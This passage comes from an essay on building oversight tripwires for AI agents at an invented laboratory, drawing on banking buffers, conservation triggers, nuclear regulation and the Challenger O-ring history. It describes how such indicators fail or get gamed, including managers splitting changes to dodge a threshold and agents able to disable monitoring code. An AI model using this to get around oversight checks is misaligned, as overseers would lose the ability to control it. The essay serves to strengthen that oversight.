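A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%. If the gap were 6.1 points instead of 5.9, the buffer would be only about 0.06 percentage points higher, so nobody has much to gain from disputing a small measurement error. If the whole 2.5% applied at a threshold of 6 points, disputes would be more likely because the same error could decide whether the full buffer applied or none of it.

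National authorities make the decision. The Financial Stability Board (2010) describes the formula as a common guide for them to use alongside a set of principles, and says the guidance should help banks anticipate their decisions. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also let authorities target one part of the economy, such as home loans. This resembles measuring the reviewed share separately for code that affects training or security.

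Critics question whether the credit-to-GDP gap suits the buffer's purpose, predicts crises well in emerging economies and can be measured reliably. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of these criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. In *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, Wezel (2019) studied a sample of EU countries and argues that the gap is not always the best indicator for covering banks' loan losses. Both papers may be right, because an indicator can show that trouble is building without showing how much capital banks will need. A long enough boom will also raise the trend against which the gap is measured.

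The invented laboratory could scale its cheaper measures to the size of the shortfall. At 1,000 AI-written changes a quarter, each percentage point of the reviewed share is ten changes, so the laboratory could pay for ten more reviews for every point below 70%, or 40 at a share of 66% and 100 at 60%. Help would then arrive earlier than under the tier that releases money only at 60%. A sliding scale makes less sense for stopping work, because agents limited to half as many changes to the monitoring code can still disable it.

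Discretion lets officials consider what the formula leaves out, but it also lets them put off unpopular decisions, as bank regulators did in the 1980s. Publishing the formula helps somewhat, because officials who depart from it have to explain why.

### Species monitored until they disappear

Conservationists often have good measurements but no agreed response. In *Counting the books while the library burns*, Lindenmayer, Piggott and Wintle (2013) list many cases in which people monitored a species until it died out, either in one area or worldwide. They blame the lack of a planned intervention.

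Surveys since the 1990s had recorded the decline of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat from an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. But no survey result obliged anyone to start a rescue while there were still enough bats to breed. The Australian government approved an attempt to breed them in captivity only in mid-2009. The rescue team found only one bat and failed to catch it, and nobody has detected the species since that August.

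*Counting the books while the library burns* recommends that every monitoring programme state how its data will inform action, specify the trigger points for intervention and calculate how likely it is to detect a change early. The calculation matters because a trigger set at a 20% decline offers little protection if the survey can't reliably detect a 30% decline.

Later work suggests ways to choose trigger points. *Decision triggers are a critical part of evidence-based conservation* (2016) mentions control charts, such as the cumulative sum, and receiver operating characteristic curves, which show how many real declines each possible trigger level would catch and how many false alarms it would give. Where data are scarce, it suggests starting from expert opinion or value judgements and refining the triggers over time. In Australia, the New South Wales Department of Planning and Environment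 gives guidelines in *Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management*.

People often attach triggers to the wrong measure. *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring* (2019) reviewed eight monitoring programmes. Only 10% of the direct measures of biodiversity, such as the number of native animals, had a trigger, compared with 54% of the surrogates, which stand in for what people want to protect. One likely reason is that managers know how to respond to changes in some surrogates. They can put out bait when fox numbers rise, but a decline in a native mammal could have many causes.

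Eight programmes are a small sample, but AI companies may prefer capability thresholds for a similar reason, since they know how to test and restrict a model. *How practitioners integrate decision triggers with existing metrics in conservation monitoring* recommends triggers that prompt discussion, such as a consultation with outside experts, where people lack the information or means for a trigger that leads straight to intervention.

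South Africa's Kruger National Park has long experience with triggers of this softer kind. Its managers use *thresholds of potential concern*, which mark points along a continuum of change. Foxcroft's *Developing thresholds of potential concern for invasive alien species* defines a threshold as the point at which people become concerned about harm to biodiversity and turn to their management options. For an invasive plant, it might be the plant's arrival in a new river catchment. The thresholds began with a rivers research programme in the 1990s. The park partly implemented those for river flow and water quality, but did not use those for unwanted changes in biodiversity for years.

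*Taking stock after a decade*, by Biggs, Ferreira and colleagues, found that the thresholds had worked in a number of instances, but that conceptual and practical problems had limited them in others. Scientists and rangers may understand the same ecosystem differently, which often delays decisions. A discussion trigger doesn't resolve such disagreements, but it can start the discussion sooner. The invented laboratory's first tier has a similar purpose and adds a six-week deadline for ending the discussion.

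### How far these comparisons apply to AI

The NRC could base a norm on what 95% of plants achieve because it regulated about a hundred of them. If a regulator applied the same rule to five AI laboratories, it would have to accept whatever the worst of them did. It could use larger groups instead, such as the 224 organisations that Bodkin and colleagues studied, which would be enough to set a norm for review comments on public code. A laboratory with 20 teams could also compare them and inspect the one with the smallest share of its work reviewed. Such norms are good enough to prompt an inspection, but they can't show that the typical team reviews enough.

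Past failures are even scarcer. If five laboratories each went three years without a serious loss of oversight, the true rate could still be as high as 18% a year for each laboratory, at 95% confidence. The same clean record at 103 reactors over five years would put the rate below 0.6% a year for each reactor. Regulators can also recognise a damaged reactor core or an insolvent bank. Nobody has yet observed a frontier laboratory whose staff can no longer regain control, so nobody knows which readings come before that point.

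This lack of accidents is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the NRC didn't base its severe thresholds on accident counts either. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 a year at each of 103 reactors would mean about one more damaged core every 970 years. Analysts estimated such risks by modelling how equipment failures and human errors combine. The invented laboratory's risk model for missed flaws uses a simple version of the same approach.

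The speed of change is a harder problem. The NRC can keep using scram thresholds based on data from the 1990s because its reactors still work much as they did then. The catch rate for planted bugs that a laboratory measures this spring may be wrong by autumn, when new agents make different mistakes. Even the NRC had to retire its indicator for the reliability of warning sirens in 2025, as emergency officials moved to a newer public alert system. A laboratory should therefore set each threshold to expire, perhaps after six months, and repeat the planted-bug tests whenever it adopts a new model. If it misses the expiry date, the stricter of the old and new levels should apply until it has done the tests.

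The rules about who must act depend much less on technical data, so they are easier to copy. A laboratory can keep a restriction in force until inspectors have found the cause of a problem, or require a senior person's signature for every exception, without any record of past disasters. But the NRC is separate from the plants it regulates and can order them to shut down, whereas a laboratory that adopts the same rules for itself has to enforce them even when that delays its own releases. Managers at Davis-Besse faced a similar conflict between rules and schedule when the reactor lid was only partly clean.

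## Testing whether a tripwire still works

Suppose a new head of safety joins the invented laboratory and learns that its tripwire hasn't fired in three years. This could mean that oversight has held up or that the tripwire has stopped working. To find out which, she can start by looking for signs of five common failures.

| What goes wrong | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| People improve the number and not the oversight | The share of changes reviewed rises while reviewers find fewer deliberately planted faults |
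| The definition changes quietly | The figure jumps in a quarter when nobody changed how they work |
| The trigger level moves as the reading approaches it | Revisions cluster in the quarters when the reading was close |
| People learn to ignore the alarm | Responses take longer, and more investigations end without a finding |
| The danger moves to something unmeasured | More incidents come from work that the indicator doesn't cover |

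### Better numbers and worse oversight

The first failure is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which people usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, and the reviewed share is vulnerable to all of them.

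*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the laboratory's 20 teams average 60%, and it exempts the best-scoring team, at 80%, from random audits. If the true shares and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of about 9 points, about half of that team's 20 points above the average is probably luck, so the best estimate of its true share is 70%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

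A measure can also stop tracking its goal outside the range in which people observed the link between them, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. Tests on teams that review 40% to 60% of their changes are a poor guide to a team that reviews 95%. If a team has 1,000 changes and 300 hours for review each quarter, it can spend 30 minutes on each change when it reviews 60% of them, but only about 19 minutes when it reviews 95%.

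In *causal* Goodhart, managers may act in good faith but do something that affects the measure but not the goal. For example, engineers who understand a change can normally explain it. If managers attach an AI-written summary to every change, engineers will be able to explain more changes without understanding any more of them.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people with aims of their own. Suppose engineers have reviewed and can explain 580 of 1,000 changes, or 58%, which is below the 60% threshold and should set off the tripwire. If a manager splits 60 of the reviewed changes in two, the figure becomes 640 of 1,060, or 60.4%, and the tripwire doesn't fire. A bonus for each reviewed change would encourage more splitting. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

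Planted faults can expose several of these problems. In another invented example, managers press a laboratory's reviewers to approve more changes, so the reviewers approve many without reading them. Review coverage, the percentage of changes that somebody has approved, rises from 70% to 90%, but the percentage of planted faults that reviewers find in those changes falls from 60% to 30%.

share of all faults caught = review coverage × share of faults found in reviewed changes

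Before the push, reviewers caught 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all faults. Now they catch 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. If the quarter's changes contain ten serious faults, the laboratory now misses 7.3 of them on average instead of 5.8, even though its chart shows a 20-point improvement.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The example shows the strong form. If detection had fallen only to 47%, reviewers would still have caught about 42% of the faults, and the extra approvals would only have wasted effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that the law is more likely to apply when very large discrepancies are fairly common, such as the one created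 when a single engineer approves hundreds of changes without reading them.

The test needs few faults to catch a fall this large. Suppose the laboratory plants 20 faults a quarter in changes that reviewers go on to approve or reject, and investigates if they find eight or fewer. It would investigate in about 6% of quarters if reviewers still found 60% of faults, and in 89% of quarters if they found only 30%. A fall from 60% to 50% would be much harder to detect.

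Engineers can learn to look specifically for planted faults. If they notice that every planted fault is a wrong sign in a formula, they will search for wrong signs. Someone outside the team should write new faults each quarter, preferably modelled on real ones that earlier reviewers missed.

### Quiet changes of definition

Suppose the laboratory reasonably decides to stop counting changes of fewer than ten lines because most are trivial. Of its 1,000 changes, 200 are that short, and people have reviewed and can explain 60 of those. The reviewed share rises from 58% (580 of 1,000) to 65% (520 of 800), even though nobody has reviewed any more changes. The percentage alone looks like a recovery, so every report should also give the two counts behind it, because a drop from 1,000 to 800 changes is hard to overlook.

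Switching to a new AI rating model can change a figure such as Anthropic's index of AI-led research even when the written definition stays the same, and the counts won't show that the model was switched.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, both raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

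The change took years. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.

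In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second O-ring might not work as a backup, and stopped classifying the joint as redundant. The shuttle therefore no longer met NASA's requirement that such systems survive a failure safely. NASA waived the requirement on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, though the man who signed it denied any connection. The waiver did not go through the formal control board, although the board's representatives signed it.

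After two more O-rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. An O-ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had held in the laboratory, so managers did not treat erosion as an obstacle to launch. The standard had changed from allowing no contact with hot gas to accepting a calculated margin of 0.005 inches.

NASA eventually adopted something close to a tripwire. In July 1985, after damage to a backup O-ring, it placed a formal constraint on further launches. The Commission found that the booster project manager at Marshall both imposed the constraint and regularly waived it. The shuttle then flew seven more times, including *Challenger*'s last flight.

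The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat departures from a standard as normal. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, with making the idea widely known. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't work at the time. Some were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later the damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted. In effect, each review compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the baseline kept moving.

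Vaughan says secrecy in the ordinary sense doesn't explain it, because everyone at the agency knew about the damage. But senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for analysis, so reviewers at each level tended to endorse the judgement of the level below.

Vaughan's account conflicts with the official one over blame. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. According to a summary in Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she refers to managers' "alleged" rule violations.

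The record supports parts of both. A waiver is a permitted procedure, so managers could follow every rule and still switch off the safeguard. But the Commission found that NASA had played down the joint problems in briefings and reports to management, which is harder to attribute to the organisation's structure alone. The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 strengthens Vaughan's case. NASA had moved or retired the managers it held responsible for *Challenger*, and their successors came to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way. The board that investigated *Columbia* drew the same parallel, but Vaughan worked on its staff, so its agreement isn't independent.

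The disagreement over whether managers were reckless or sincerely mistaken matters less for judging a tripwire than it might seem, because in either case a person responsible for the schedule was able to waive the constraint, flight after flight.

If someone has recorded when a threshold was changed, a reviewer can check whether the changes came when the reading was close to it. Suppose a laboratory revised its trigger level in three of the last ten quarters, and those were the only three in which the share was within 4 points of it. If the timing of the revisions were unrelated to the readings, the chance of that pattern would be 1 in 120.

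### Ignored alarms and unmeasured work

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them, and reported that 83% were false. It also cites hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid, and others in which staff responded more slowly to real events as a result. Conklin and colleagues regard ignoring such alarms as rational, given people's experience, but disastrous when an alarm is real.

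A tripwire with quarterly readings raises so few alarms that two or three false ones may be all the managers have ever seen. The head of safety should therefore check how each alarm ended. If the first investigation took two weeks, the second took five, and the third finished on the last day of the six-week deadline with the same explanation as the second, people have probably stopped taking the alarm seriously. For comprehension audits, Bodkin and colleagues suggest a similar check that tracks the time between requesting an audit and holding the meeting. They would report the slowest 5% as well as the median, because the median can look good despite a few long delays.

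Conklin and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that people become complacent when automation is reliably right. They suggest having people review a sample of automatically handled cases, even when nothing seems wrong.

The danger can also move outside what the tripwire measures, much as the leak at Davis-Besse was too small for the plant's leak indicator. Suppose the laboratory's agents make 1,000 changes a quarter to its training code, of which people have reviewed and can explain 800. The agents also make 200 changes a quarter to the filters that select training data, which nobody reviews or counts. Two years later, the training code figures are the same, but the agents make 1,500 filter changes a quarter. The reported share is still 80%, but the share of all changes that people have reviewed and can explain has fallen from 67% to 32%.

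The head of safety can check what fraction of all agent activity the indicator covers, and whether that fraction is shrinking. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a covert project could escape their audits, but point out that large-scale AI research needs a lot of computing power, which laboratories already track. Any project that appears in the computing records but not in the indicator needs an explanation.

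### Replays, drills and recomputation

Some failures show no signs until the tripwire is needed, so the head of safety can also test it directly. She can start with a *back-test*, applying the rule to past data to see when it would have fired.

The Commission published a flight-by-flight record of O-ring damage, so anyone can test a rule for stopping launches against past flights. The table shows the results for four possible rules. The first three count erosion of a primary O-ring in any main booster joint.

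| Rule | First fires | Further flights before *Challenger*'s last |
|---|---|---|
| Any erosion | After flight 2, November 1981 | 22 |
| Erosion on two of the last four flights | After flight 11, April 1984 | 13 |
| Erosion on three flights in a row | After flight 12, August 1984 | 12 |
| Erosion deeper than 0.090 inches in a joint between case segments | Never | – |

The last rule sets the limit at 0.090 inches, the maximum erosion that Thiokol had calculated, and applies it to the kind of joint that failed on *Challenger*. The deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in such a joint was 0.053 inches, on the second flight. The limit would have looked like a safeguard, but erosion that deep could have recurred on every flight without reaching it.

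People who already know the outcome can easily choose a rule that would have worked. In a fair back-test, testers therefore choose the rule before looking at the data, use the readings as they were first recorded, and count the false alarms the rule would have raised. In NASA's case, nobody can say how many of the early alarms should count as false, because the flights returned safely but the design was faulty throughout.

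The invented laboratory has no disaster to replay, so it can simulate a decline by taking three years of stable readings and subtracting 2 points from the first quarter, 4 from the second, and so on. The cumulative-sum alarm should then fire in about the sixth quarter and the 60% trigger in about the tenth. The laboratory can also compare past readings with the results of comprehension audits, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for their measures of attention. If teams with a high reviewed share fail as many audits as teams with a low one, the share isn't measuring understanding.

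A back-test checks only the rule, so testing the response requires a drill. Someone outside the chain of command enters a false reading of 59% without warning the people who must act on it. That person then records who received the alarm, how long they took to decide, and whether the freeze on new agent permissions started automatically when the deadline passed. To test the tier that stops work, the laboratory could block one team's agents for an hour. It should tell everyone afterwards that the reading was false, and it should hold drills rarely so that people don't start to assume every alarm is a drill.

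The trigger level should reflect the results. The current level of 60% assumes a response time of three quarters. If a drill shows that hiring and training extra reviewers would extend the response time to five quarters, the formula gives a new level of 50 + (2 × 5) + 4 = 64%.

An outsider should also recompute the indicator from the original records, using only the written definition, because using the laboratory's own software would reproduce any mistakes in it. She should get exactly the same number, and any difference means the definition is ambiguous or someone has departed from it. If she also draws a new sample and questions the reviewers herself, chance alone can produce a gap. Two samples that each have an error of 4 points will usually agree to within about 6 points, so a gap between 61% and 57% is no cause for concern, but one between 61% and 52% is. Bodkin and colleagues recommend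 keeping audit records in a tamper-proof system and rotating the auditors, and both make sense here too.

A test can damage the system it checks. NASA checked the O-rings before launch by forcing air between them, and in 1984 it raised the standard test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The Commission found that the air was probably blowing holes in the protective putty, through which hot gas could then reach the O-rings. The joints between case segments had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the change they showed damage on more than half of flights. A laboratory that plants faults in its training code runs a similar risk, so it should list every fault and confirm that it has removed each one before using the code in a training run.

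Finally, the laboratory should log every change to the definition or the trigger level as openly as it logs a new baseline. Each entry should include the date, the reason, the person who approved the change, the figure under both the old and the new rules, and the reading at the time. Without the reading, nobody can later check whether changes tend to be made when the reading is near the trigger level.

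### Who may change a trigger level

The people whose releases depend on a tripwire shouldn't be able to loosen or waive it. At NASA, the project manager had that power. The Commission was also surprised to learn that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold.

A separate safety office may not be enough. The Commission recommended one with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office, but Vaughan reports that it lacked that authority and that safety staff at each NASA centre were still funded by the activities they oversaw. In the invented laboratory, the head of safety could propose a lower trigger level and a board committee could approve it, with the outside auditor receiving a copy before the change takes effect.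 Her budget shouldn't depend on the executives whose releases she can delay.

The timing matters as much as the authority, because people can argue about the evidence for a level only while no particular release depends on it. A stricter level can take effect immediately, but a looser one should therefore take effect only after a delay, and only if the share is still well above the existing level. If the delay is two quarters, the laboratory could require a reading of at least 68%, which allows 4 points for two quarters of decline and 4 for measurement error.

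This rule will sometimes keep a bad threshold in force. If the measure is at 62% when new evidence shows that the threshold should have been 55%, the laboratory will still have to restrict work that was probably safe. The board could grant a single exception with a fixed end date, but it should record that the tripwire fired and the board overrode it, and leave the threshold unchanged. Otherwise the exception becomes the standard for the next decision, as happened with the space shuttle's O-rings.

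None of this will stop a company that is determined to change its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection against pressure to weaken comprehension audits is an external mandate that covers all competitors.

### Whether fixed triggers can keep up with AI

A more basic objection is that AI changes too fast for any fixed trigger. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB argues that a bank's rules for its AI agents can't stay fixed, because agents act faster than people can change the policies governing them. He wants banks to revisit their escalation points as agents take on new tasks. His article is a short opinion piece from a technology vendor, but the problem is real, since planted-fault results go out of date as agents change.

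Continuously revising a tripwire's level would solve that problem but defeat most of the tripwire's purpose, since managers could always cite some change in the technology to justify a new level. A scheduled expiry date is better, because someone then has to justify each new level with new results from planted-fault tests.

The laboratory must also decide in advance what happens if no renewal is agreed. Like the automatic freeze after a missed deadline, a stricter fallback of, say, 66% gives people who want to keep working a reason to commission the tests early.

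Renewal has to follow the same timing rule. With the share at 62%, the laboratory may renew the level at 60% or raise it, but not lower it. The fallback would fire immediately at 62%, so managers would be under heavy pressure to approve a renewal on weak evidence. The outside auditor, not the managers, should therefore confirm that the tests took place and that their results support the level.

The fallback also gives bargaining power to anyone who wants a stricter level. A cautious committee member could get one by blocking a well-supported renewal. The laboratory can limit this power by keeping the fallback only moderately stricter and by sending a deadlock to an outside panel with 30 days to decide. The 66% level would apply in the meantime, so some work would probably stop unnecessarily.
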